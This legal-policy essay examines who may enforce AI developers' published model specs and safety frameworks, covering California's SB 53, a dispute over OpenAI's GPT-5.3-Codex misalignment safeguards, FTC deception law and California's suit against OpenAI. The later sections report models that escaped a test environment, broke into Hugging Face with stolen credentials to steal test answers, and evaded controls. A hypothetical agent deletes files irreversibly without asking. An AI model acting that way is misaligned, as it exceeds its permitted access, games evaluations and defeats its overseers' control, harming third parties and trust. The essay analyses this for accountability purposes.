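# Who should have standing to enforce an AI developer's published behavioral commitments

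## What developers publish, and what standing to enforce it means

Companies that develop large AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, publish commitments about how the models should behave and how the company will manage severe risks. Customers, journalists, legislators and the public can read these commitments but did not negotiate or sign them. When a developer breaks a commitment, anyone who wants to enforce it must first persuade a court or regulator that he or she has standing, which is the right to bring that particular claim. It is unsettled who has standing to enforce these commitments and who should have it. Consumer law, contract law, charity law, company law and trust law offer grounds for giving it to different people.

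### Model specifications and safety frameworks

A model specification is a developer's public account of how it wants its models to behave, including whose instructions they should follow, what they should refuse, and when they should check with a person before acting. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier developers around the world have begun to publish such documents with little independent guidance on how to write them. OpenAI issued the current version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, calls the document "our public description of how we want our models to behave". One rule in the spec, reproduced by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, begins "GPT should treat the side effects of its actions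 as real" and makes an exception where someone has explicitly told the model otherwise. Anthropic calls the specification for its model Claude a constitution, and *Claude’s Constitution* warns that "Claude's behavior might not always reflect the constitution's ideals".

A safety framework is a developer's public policy on testing for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or large-scale hacking, and on the safeguards that each level of risk requires. Typically, if tests show that a model has reached a certain level of dangerous capability, the company commits to putting certain protections in place before release. OpenAI calls its framework the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the framework deals with risks from the most advanced capabilities, while the Spec deals with how models should behave across a wide range of situations.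 So a framework mostly concerns what the company does, while a specification mostly concerns what the model does. This difference matters legally because a company decides its own conduct directly but can shape its model's conduct only through training, which is imperfect.

### Descriptions, promises and aspirations

Both documents mix statements that the law treats differently. Some describe present practice. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, for example, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it uses automated monitoring to detect possible violations of its usage policies and that, after human review, it may refer cases of imminent serious physical harm to the police. Such a statement is already true or false when someone reads it. Consumer law considers it deceptive if it is false, matters to customers and would probably mislead a reasonable one, whether or not anyone would call it a promise.

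In other sentences, the company promises future conduct. Anthropic promises in the constitution to be open "about the ways in which Claude's behavior comes apart from our intentions". The technology site The Decoder reported that Anthropic has also pledged to keep the weights of its deployed models (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) for as long as the company exists. OpenAI likewise describes parts of its Spec as "public commitments". One is never to use system messages (instructions the company can insert into a conversation without the user seeing them) to compromise ChatGPT's objectivity on purpose. A company that breaks a promise has not necessarily made a false statement, since it may have intended to keep the promise when it published it. A claimant therefore needs either a rule that makes the promise binding, such as contract law or a statute, or evidence that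 the company never intended to keep it.

Most of a specification consists of aspirations for how a model will behave, usually with the verb "should". OpenAI writes that its Spec is "not a claim that our models already behave this way perfectly today", and its drafters usually aim for zero to three months ahead. The company gives several reasons for the gap: training lags behind changes to the text, training can teach the wrong behavior by accident, no training process covers every situation, and a model may produce the right outputs in training for reasons that fail elsewhere. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reported that the October 2026 announcement repeated the caveat.

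Courts often dismiss aspirational language as puffery, meaning praise or ambition too vague to count as a statement of fact or a promise. A caveat like OpenAI's helps that defense but probably does not make it complete, because a reader may fairly take a stated aim to mean that the company is pursuing it and does not already know that the product on sale falls well short. The more specific the statement, and the more the company knew, the harder it is to call the statement puffery. Developers increasingly know how well their models comply. With its March 2026 explanation, OpenAI released a set of tests called Model Spec Evals and a chart of how well successive models complied with each part of the Spec. Such testing also produces dated evidence of a company's own shortfalls, which gives developers a reason not to do it.

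Many sentences are hard to classify. "We are committed to safeguarding individuals' privacy in their interactions with AI" was one of the Spec's "red-line principles" in 2025, and Mowshowitz found those principles unchanged in the 2026 version. A claimant would call it a promise, while the company's lawyers would call it an aspiration or, at most, a description of the company's attitude.

### Four separate questions

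Arguments about holding developers to their word tend to run together four questions that courts keep apart.

1. Does the statement bind the developer at all? The claimant needs a cause of action, meaning a legal rule that the developer has allegedly broken and that lets a court give a remedy. A contract can supply one, and so can a ban on deceptive advertising or one of the new state laws that require developers to follow their own safety frameworks. Without a cause of action even a badly injured claimant loses.

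2. Who may sue under that rule? This is the question of standing. Some statutes leave enforcement to public officials. Others contain a private right of action, which lets other people sue as well.

3. What must the claimant prove? In a deception case it may be enough that the statement would probably mislead a reasonable consumer. A contract claim requires a promise, a breach and usually a loss, and a negligence claim requires carelessness that caused the harm. Often the best evidence is the developer's internal test results. Officials with investigative powers can demand those before they file a case, whereas a private claimant usually has to get past the developer's first motion to dismiss.

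4. What can the court order? It might award compensation, impose a penalty payable to the state, or issue an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it.

A good answer to one question doesn't guarantee a good answer to the others. An attorney general, a state's chief law officer, may be able to sue even if nobody has lost money. When people have lost something, the attorney general may win a large penalty without any of it going to them. An injured customer may recover the value of lost work without changing the practice that caused the loss.

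### Why private plaintiffs need an injury and officials usually do not

Under Article III of the US Constitution, a plaintiff in federal court must show an injury that is traceable to the defendant's conduct and that a favorable judgment would redress. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the injury must be "concrete", meaning real and not abstract, and a private plaintiff cannot meet that test merely by alleging that the defendant violated a federal statute.

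The leading modern case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit reporting agency, had wrongly flagged 8,185 consumers as potential terrorists or drug traffickers. Pierce Atwood's *Supreme Court Addresses Concrete Harm, Limits Standing in FCRA Class Action* reports that TransUnion sent misleading reports on only 1,853 of them to third parties. The other 6,332 had the same false alert in their files, but no outsider received it during the period at issue. A jury awarded damages to everyone in the class. The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four, holding that only people whom the violation had concretely harmed could seek damages in federal court. This excluded the 6,332, even though TransUnion had broken the same statute in handling their files.

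The class also complained that TransUnion had failed to give consumers their complete files on request, as the statute required. The Court found that only the named plaintiff, Sergio Ramirez, had standing on that claim. This matters for AI developers because many of their commitments are to disclose information. If Congress allowed anyone to sue a developer that withheld test results it had promised to publish, a member of the public who could show no consequence beyond not having seen the results would probably still lack standing in federal court.

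A plaintiff must also have standing for each remedy separately. The law firm Alston & Bird (2021) noted in its analysis of the decision that a plaintiff who faces an imminent and substantial risk of future harm may be able to seek an injunction. That plaintiff cannot recover damages for a risk that has not come about. Some people whom a badly tested model endangers but has not yet hurt could therefore seek an injunction. Few would qualify, because the risks that safety frameworks address are mostly remote for any one person, even if they are large for the public as a whole.

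Public officials stand on different ground. The U.S. Supreme Court derives its standing rules from the separation of powers, and on that view enforcing the law for the general good is work for the executive, while a private litigant brings only his or her own grievance. When an attorney general sues under the state's consumer statute, the breach of the state's law is itself the wrong, and the legislature has already assigned the official to pursue it. The official usually needs no injured customer to begin. (A state that sues in federal court over its own losses does have to show them.)

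Article III does not bind state courts, so each state's constitution, statutes and case law determine who may sue there. Some states apply a test close to the federal one, and others hear claims from people with no personal loss if the legislature has allowed it. A state court can therefore hear a claim that a federal court must dismiss. When the breach of a commitment leaves few obvious victims, the choice of court may decide the case.

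### A promise to everyone

A harder problem is identifying who received a developer's promise. In an ordinary contract, the recipient can enforce the promise. Developers make their commitments to the public at large, and it is not obvious that any single reader has received anything. OpenAI describes the Model Spec's main audience as human, and lists its own employees, users, developers, researchers and policymakers. Anthropic wrote its constitution primarily for Claude, and The Decoder describes the pledge about model weights as one of several commitments from Anthropic to Claude, but Claude cannot go to court. Both companies have dedicated the texts to the public domain, which lets anyone copy them but gives no one a right to enforce the commitments.

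If every reader could sue, a developer would face claims from people who never used its products and lost nothing, and its lawyers would reasonably advise it to publish fewer or vaguer commitments. But a developer that breaks a commitment risks only its reputation if no reader can sue. The candidates for standing all have a more specific connection to the developer than readers in general: they hold a public office, bought the product, gave money, own shares, suffered a loss, or were appointed to oversee the company.

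The voluntary AI commitments that the White House obtained from companies provide some evidence of what happens when nobody is responsible for enforcing commitments. Seven companies agreed to the eight commitments in July 2023, eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included testing by outside experts, securing model weights, labeling AI-generated content and public reporting. The government created no mechanism to monitor them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each a verbatim excerpt from the text. They then searched the 16 companies' own publications, up to December 31, 2024, for evidence that each company had done what each indicator described.

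The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. The average score for the security of model weights was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found too little public evidence, not that they found a breach. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never agreed to publish proof, and they have decent reasons not to disclose how they guard their weights. Some signatories largely do not develop models, so the commitment hardly fitted them. Vague wording was another problem. One indicator is whether a company "advances AI safety research", and almost any large developer could probably point to something that qualifies.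 Wang and colleagues do establish that, for roughly half of what these companies told the White House they would do, an outsider relying on their publications could not confirm that they had done it, but the 53% figure is not the share of promises kept.

The scores describe the record only as of the end of 2024. Since then, some developers have disclosed more about their models' behavior, as OpenAI has with its published tests, and some states have made safety frameworks binding. The companies had said they would follow the White House commitments until regulation on the same issues took effect, so it is now arguable how far those commitments still apply. Outsiders still have difficulty checking compliance. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article on the October revision, how well OpenAI's models follow the Spec can be tested only in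 use.

### A running example

A hypothetical case helps compare the possible enforcers. A developer sells an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a customer's computer systems. The developer states in its published specification that "the agent will ask before any irreversible action." Before the release of a new version, the developer's staff test it and find that it fails to ask in 8% of the cases where it should. The developer releases the version anyway without changing the sentence, then rewrites the sentence ten days later.

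During those ten days, while working for a paying customer, the agent permanently deletes the customer's files. It also deletes files belonging to a stranger who uses the same server and has never dealt with the developer.

The sentence is firmer than its real counterparts. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI wrote that the model "should minimize side effects — especially irreversible ones", and gave the example of an assistant violating this by bulk-deleting old emails without asking for confirmation. The company has since described this guidance as considerations to balance against others, such as finishing the task quickly. Mowshowitz noted that in October 2026 OpenAI moved the rule from the Spec's highest level of authority, which no user can override, to a level that a user can override with an explicit instruction. A real developer would thus have more room to argue than the one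 in the example, whose sentence uses "will" where OpenAI uses "should" and includes no exceptions.

The customer, unlike the stranger, has a contract with the developer. Either may or may not have read the specification. Every other user of the agent could read the same sentence during those ten days, ran the same 8% risk, and lost nothing.

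## A statute that binds a developer to its own framework: the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Unlike the White House commitments, safety frameworks have had an enforcer in California since January 2026, when Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect. If a large developer breaks its own framework, the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty. In February a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its framework, but the group itself could not sue.

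### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill on frontier models, SB 1047, in 2024 and then convened a group of experts to advise on a new approach (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). The resulting law, SB 53, lets each developer decide what to promise in its framework and then makes those promises binding.

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, gives the full text of the statute. The main duties fall on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, such as publishing a short report with each new model.

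SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of a listed kind, such as a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the risks of using its models inside the company. SB 53 leaves the thresholds and safeguards to the developer, but the requirement to "comply with" the framework makes it legally binding.

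This duty does not cover model specifications. The promise in the running example, that an agent will ask before any irreversible action, would fall under the duty only if the developer had also put it in its framework.

A separate rule bars all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bars large frontier developers from making such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. The rule exempts a statement only if the developer both made it in good faith and was reasonable to make it in the circumstances. A developer that fails to follow its framework has no equivalent defense, even if it misread the framework in good faith.

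Developers can still change their frameworks. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but no official has to approve the justification. The statute's text leaves unclear whether the developer may act on the new version before publishing it.

The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and the state must recover it in a civil action "brought only by the Attorney General". Late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. An earlier version would also have required annual outside audits of compliance from 2030, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but the enacted law does not.

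The attorney general's exclusive power covers only the penalty. SB 53 preserves rights and remedies under existing law, so people with a claim under consumer, contract or company law keep it. It is less clear whether a private plaintiff could use a breach of SB 53 as the "unlawful" act in a case under California's Unfair Competition Law.

### The disputed clause

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on February 5, 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity, according to the accompanying safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). A High model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI was not certain that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this, but applied the rating as a precaution because the model had passed the company's thresholds on all three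 of its hacking evaluations.

A table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists four safeguard measures for High cybersecurity capability. One calls for "large-scale internal deployment" to have safeguards "against misalignment" that meet the company's High standard. Misalignment here means that a model acts against its developer's intentions, for instance by deceiving its overseers or sabotaging their research.

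The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies' safety policies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by going ahead without these safeguards. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It had already explained its position in the system card, where it called its own wording "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability.

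Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, disagreed: "it doesn't look ambiguous to me." Calvin was not neutral, since the California Legislature lists Encode as one of the bill's three sponsors.

The table has separate columns for capabilities, risks and safeguards. The phrase "in conjunction with" comes from the risk column, where OpenAI explains that an autonomous model able to bypass monitoring could undermine the company's control of every other risk. The safeguard column sets two conditions, applying safeguards against misuse to "external deployment" and those against misalignment to "large-scale internal deployment". It doesn't mention autonomy, although it would have been the obvious place for a drafter to add a third condition.

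Another table also supports the Midas Project's reading. In it, OpenAI lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a potential response when a model has long-range autonomy and a High rating in any tracked category, so the cybersecurity clause would add very little if it also depended on autonomy. Ten months before the dispute, Stein-Perlman (2025), in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, read the clause in much the same way as the Midas Project, though with the qualifier "probably".

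OpenAI's reading makes more sense given the purpose of the safeguards. Under the framework, staff first identify the plausible ways a risk could lead to severe harm, then choose safeguards that address them. The safeguard column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines". If a model cannot act alone for long, it is hard to see how it could cause the harm described in the risk column, and a safeguard against that harm would achieve little.

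But the framework already provides for a model that lacks autonomy. It lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" as one of the claims OpenAI may use to show that it has guarded against misalignment. This suggests that OpenAI is meant to demonstrate a lack of autonomy in the required safeguards report, not treat it as a reason to skip the report.

OpenAI would have struggled to demonstrate it. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust evaluations for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies, though a spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts had confirmed the conclusion. The card also describes tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, in which the model was still producing new results on difficult cyber tasks after "tens of hours of analysis". This is some evidence of autonomy, though it falls short of an undirected attack. OpenAI also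 conceded that its monitoring of internal use, which could not stop harm as it happened, would not be adequate for a safeguards report.

The Midas Project therefore has the better reading, although OpenAI's is not frivolous. An attorney general would still need to prove that OpenAI was using the model internally on a large scale, because releasing it to customers does not trigger this clause. OpenAI holds most of the evidence of such use. If the state proved large-scale internal use, OpenAI's good faith might reduce the penalty but would not excuse the breach. A claim that OpenAI had misled the public about its compliance would be weaker, because the company disclosed its interpretation when it released the model.

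SB 53 has no rule for interpreting an ambiguous framework. In contract cases, courts often read unclear wording against the party that drafted it, which would favor the state here. But they are more reluctant to penalize someone for breaking an unclear rule.

### What the watchdog could and could not do

The Midas Project could publish its accusation and send the evidence to the attorney general, but it could not sue for the penalty, demand OpenAI's test results or require the attorney general to explain a decision not to act. SB 53 lets members of the public report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but a missing safeguard is not in itself such an incident.

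OpenAI employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents are in a stronger position, because they may report violations to the attorney general and can sue if the company retaliates or tries to silence them by contract. *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, by the law firm Steptoe, describes this as a private right of action for whistleblowers. But the court in such a case decides how the company treated the employee, and it need not decide whether the company followed its framework.

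The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have followed. California did sue OpenAI in November 2026, but that was a consumer-protection case, which the next section covers. Outsiders cannot tell whether the office accepted OpenAI's reading, is still investigating, or had more urgent work.

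The same clause came up again in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a test. The models reportedly operated on their own for days. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean ...* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, argued that OpenAI could no longer defend itself by claiming its models lack long-range autonomy. The incident reveals little about what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February, but it undercuts the same defense for the newer models.

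By then OpenAI had changed its legal position. On May 28, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to address SB 53 and European rules, and said that the Preparedness Framework includes practices beyond current legal requirements. In February, Nolan had described OpenAI's safety commitments as legally binding in California, but in July called the Preparedness Framework voluntary. Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, published by the Midas Project, that Anthropic had similarly separated its compliance document from its main safety policy before SB 53 took effect. Gallagher describes the compliance document as much thinner, with no binding safeguards attached to its risk levels.

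If courts accept these separate documents as the frameworks that SB 53 requires, a company will no longer violate the law merely by departing from its fuller policy. False statements in the fuller policy about managing catastrophic risk would still be illegal, but the attorney general would have to prove that the company misled people. That is harder than proving that it broke a rule, and good faith is a defense.

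### New York and Illinois

Two more states have similar laws that take effect at the start of 2027. New York's RAISE Act also relies on the attorney general to bring cases. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and $3 million for later ones, according to Governor Kathy Hochul's office when she signed the act in December 2025. The higher maximum for repeat violations gives New York slightly more leverage than California, but both sums are small for a company with billions in revenue.

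Illinois went further on verification. Its SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor with access to internal records could have checked how widely OpenAI was using GPT-5.3-Codex and what evidence the company had about the model's autonomy. Its findings would give an attorney general a much better starting point than a watchdog's reading of public documents. But an audit is of limited use when the framework itself is weak. Gallagher expects Anthropic would probably pass an audit against its compliance document, because the company designed that document to be easy to satisfy.

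### Should other people be able to sue?

Legislators had a practical reason to leave private lawsuits out of SB 53. An earlier bill had been vetoed, and even Gallagher, who criticizes SB 53, accepts that a bill had to build on the industry's existing approach to pass. Letting the public sue would probably have provoked much stronger opposition.

Businesses that oppose private rights of action in technology law often cite Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. It lets people claim at least $1,000 per violation from companies that collect fingerprints or face scans without proper consent. The Illinois Supreme Court held in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019) that plaintiffs need not show harm beyond the violation, and in *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023) that every scan can be a separate violation. White Castle estimated that it could owe its workers more than $17 billion. Legislators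 amended the act in 2024 to limit each person to one recovery.

Because developers write their own safety frameworks, wide standing would give them a reason to write vaguely, as with any published commitment, and would expose the most candid companies to the most lawsuits. An attorney general, by contrast, can decline to sue in a close case. Private litigation might also force companies to disclose security details that SB 53 allows them to redact from published documents.

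Experience in Texas suggests otherwise. The state has had a comparable biometric law since 2009, but only its attorney general can enforce it. That office brought its first case in 2022, against Meta, which settled for $1.4 billion in 2024. Facebook users in Illinois had already won approval of a $650 million settlement in 2021. The Texas attorney general recovered more, but only after 13 years without a case. Developers replace their models every few months, so even a much shorter delay would make enforcing a safety framework nearly useless.

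The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows another problem with relying on one official. When the attorney general takes no public action, the meaning of the clause stays unresolved, and the company that wrote it can keep applying its own interpretation. Gallagher notes that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model's release, and doubts that a $1 million penalty deters a company valued at $730 billion.

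These arguments leave room for an option between enforcement by the attorney general alone and damages for everyone. The trouble with the Illinois biometric act came mainly from multiplying damages, and a legislature could let outsiders sue without offering any. For example, it could let an established watchdog group ask a state court to declare what a framework requires, or to order compliance, after giving the attorney general time to act first. California already uses a notice period in Proposition 65, its law on warnings about toxic chemicals. Private enforcers must wait 60 days and cannot sue if a public prosecutor is already pursuing the case.

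Proposition 65 also has a reputation for lawsuits that aim at quick settlements, so the rules on legal fees would need careful drafting. And a developer that lost could still rewrite the clause for its next model. Even so, a right limited in this way seems better than the present arrangement, because it would have let a judge decide what OpenAI's clause required, with little risk of ruinous liability.

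### Federal attempts to override state laws

All of this depends on the state laws remaining in force. Congress can preempt state law, meaning override it with federal law, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where it is preempted. As of early December 2026, Congress has not preempted state laws on frontier AI.

The Trump administration has tried both litigation and legislation. According to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026), a 2025 executive order directed the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws for a Justice Department task force, and named only Colorado's. On April 24, 2026, the Justice Department moved to join a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI against the Colorado law. The suit does not challenge SB 53. xAI has separately challenged a California law on disclosing training data, and was appealing a district court's refusal to block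 it, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress preempt state AI laws. Gallagher points out that it proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent verification in their place. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, the draft contained federal rules on transparency, incident reporting, whistleblowers and independent verification organizations, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

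DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that the draft could displace all three state laws on frontier developers. LawAI, a legal research institute, opposed the draft as written but would welcome a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. Obernolte and Trahan introduced a related bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in House committees.

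Senators were negotiating their own proposal in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that it would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. A day later, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress was nowhere near a consensus and that Trump still opposed regulation. Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) predicts that the patchwork of state laws will outlast the election but considers a federal standard possible now. If that standard preempts the state laws, its drafters will have to decide again who may enforce a developer's framework.

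## Consumer-protection authorities: California's suit against OpenAI

Officials can also enforce published commitments under general consumer law, without an AI-specific statute. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main national consumer-protection agency in the United States, and the state attorneys general can sue companies that deceive the public. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's general consumer law, alleging that the company had misled the public about how safely it tests its models.

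### When a broken commitment is deceptive

The FTC enforces Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The agency set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement, and courts have largely followed it. A statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning that it would probably affect what the consumer buys or does. The FTC need not prove that the company intended to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money.

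Statements of present practice fit this test best. For example, OpenAI's statement in the Model Spec that it uses automated monitoring would have been false when published if OpenAI did no such monitoring. The only real dispute would be over materiality, and the FTC could point to parents or employers who chose ChatGPT partly because they believed OpenAI monitored it for misuse.

A promise is harder to challenge as deceptive, because the company may have meant it at the time. Suppose OpenAI kept its commitment never to use system messages to intentionally compromise ChatGPT's objectivity for a year, and then broke it. The FTC treats a promise that a company leaves on its website as a continuing claim about what the company does, so the promise becomes deceptive once the practice changes. Rewriting the promise afterwards does little to protect the company. In 2004 the FTC charged Gateway Learning,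 which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading program, with renting out customers' personal information after promising not to. Gateway had then changed its privacy policy to allow the rentals, and the FTC alleged that it was unfair to apply the new policy to information collected under the old one. Gateway settled and gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals.

Aspirational statements are the hardest to enforce. OpenAI's line that a model "should minimize side effects" states a goal, and OpenAI warns elsewhere that its models do not always meet its goals. The FTC would have to show that a reasonable consumer would infer something more, such as that the model usually follows the rule, and that this inference was false.

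In the running example, "the agent will ask before any irreversible action" is a claim about how a product performs. The FTC expects companies to have a reasonable basis for such claims before making them. This developer's own tests contradicted the claim, so the FTC would have a strong case even if the agent had never deleted anything.

### Voluntary pledges in earlier FTC cases

The closest precedent for enforcing a voluntary pledge comes from privacy law. The European Union restricts transfers of personal data to countries with weaker protections. From 2000, American companies could receive this data under the Safe Harbor scheme if they certified each year to the US Commerce Department that they followed certain privacy principles. The EU's highest court struck down Safe Harbor in 2015 and its successor, Privacy Shield, in 2020.

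Companies could choose whether to join Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, and Congress passed no law requiring members to keep their commitments. The FTC relied on Section 5, reasoning that companies made a factual claim when they told the public they took part. It brought about 40 cases over Safe Harbor and more than 20 over Privacy Shield. Most involved companies that had let their certification lapse, or had never completed it, while their websites still claimed membership. Twelve companies, including three professional football teams, settled on a single day in January 2014.

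The FTC less often accused a Safe Harbor member of breaking the principles themselves. It first did so in 2011, over Buzz, a social network that Google had built into Gmail. The FTC alleged that Google had used Gmail customers' information for a new purpose without giving them the notice and choice that the principles required. Google paid nothing but accepted an order that included 20 years of outside privacy audits. A year later it paid $22.5 million to settle allegations that it had violated the order by misrepresenting how it tracked users of Apple's Safari browser.

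These cases show that lying about a voluntary pledge can be unlawful. They also suggest which AI commitments the FTC could enforce most easily. Membership of Safe Harbor was a yes-or-no fact that an investigator could check in a public register. A developer's claim that a named outside group tested a model before release is similar. It would be harder to establish whether a company "advances AI safety research", as signatories of the White House commitments said they would.

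### Limits on the FTC

Federal appeals courts have held since the 1970s that the FTC Act contains no private right of action, so private citizens cannot enforce Section 5. A customer or watchdog group can only complain to the FTC. If the agency does nothing, they usually cannot challenge its inaction, because the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that courts generally cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce.

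The FTC also has trouble recovering money. For decades it asked federal courts to make companies repay customers under a provision that allows a "permanent injunction". A lower court used that provision to order a payday lender to pay $1.27 billion, but in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court unanimously held that the provision does not authorize repayment. The FTC must now usually win a case before its own administrative judges and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent, which can take years.

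The agency can generally fine a company for violating an existing order or a specific rule, but not for a first deceptive statement. In the running example, the developer would probably face an order not to repeat a claim it has already withdrawn, and the customer who lost files would wait a long time for any money. *AMG* does not restrict the states, whose consumer statutes commonly allow penalties for a first violation. This is one reason state attorneys general have become the more important enforcers against AI developers.

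### The attack on Hugging Face

The suit centers on a July 2026 incident in which models that had escaped from an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. The AI agents running on these models used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

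According to the state, the intrusion involved about 700 agents and lasted roughly two and a half days (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

OpenAI does not dispute that the attack happened. It announced the attack on July 21 and acknowledged in an August 26 report that the models had bypassed its controls and also compromised parts of its own research infrastructure. The legal dispute is about what OpenAI had told the public beforehand, what it knew, and whether its conduct was unlawful.

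City & State PA (2026) reported that in August a coalition of attorneys general wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company "may have violated State and federal law", including consumer-protection statutes. The agents behind the attack had escaped from a test, but the Pennsylvania Attorney General's press release, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, attributed it to an experimental model that OpenAI had "released". The distinction matters in consumer law because nobody had bought the experimental versions involved.

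### What California alleges

California Attorney General Bonta filed the case in San Francisco Superior Court, a state court, against OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and the public benefit corporation that runs its business. He has separate powers over the foundation because it is a charity, but this suit does not depend on them. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* pleads the facts "based on information and belief", the usual phrase for allegations that a plaintiff believes but has not yet proved.

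The suit mainly claims that OpenAI misled customers and the public about its safeguards. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. OpenAI also allegedly claimed that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in sandboxes (closed environments) secure enough to keep them from escaping and causing real damage.

According to the complaint, OpenAI deliberately left out or removed the safeguards used in its public models during training and experiments. Bonta alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had left the test environment and were misusing other people's resources. OpenAI allegedly learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later.

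If OpenAI made these assurances in the terms that Bonta describes, they are mostly statements of present practice, so the state need not show that any promise was binding. The claim of constant oversight looks the most vulnerable, because it is hard to reconcile with the fact that hundreds of agents carried out an attack and OpenAI heard about it from the victim. The case against the sandbox claim is less clear, because one escape does not prove that the description was false when OpenAI made it. The alleged earlier warnings are therefore important. A court could also dismiss words such as "robust" as puffery, so much will depend on OpenAI's exact wording.

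OpenAI may also argue that these statements did not matter to consumers. Someone who pays for ChatGPT to draft emails may not care how the company tests unreleased models. Bonta can answer that some customers, particularly businesses that give OpenAI's agents access to their systems, would care a great deal about whether OpenAI can control those agents. But the attack's main victim was another company, which would have been in danger whether or not it had read OpenAI's assurances.

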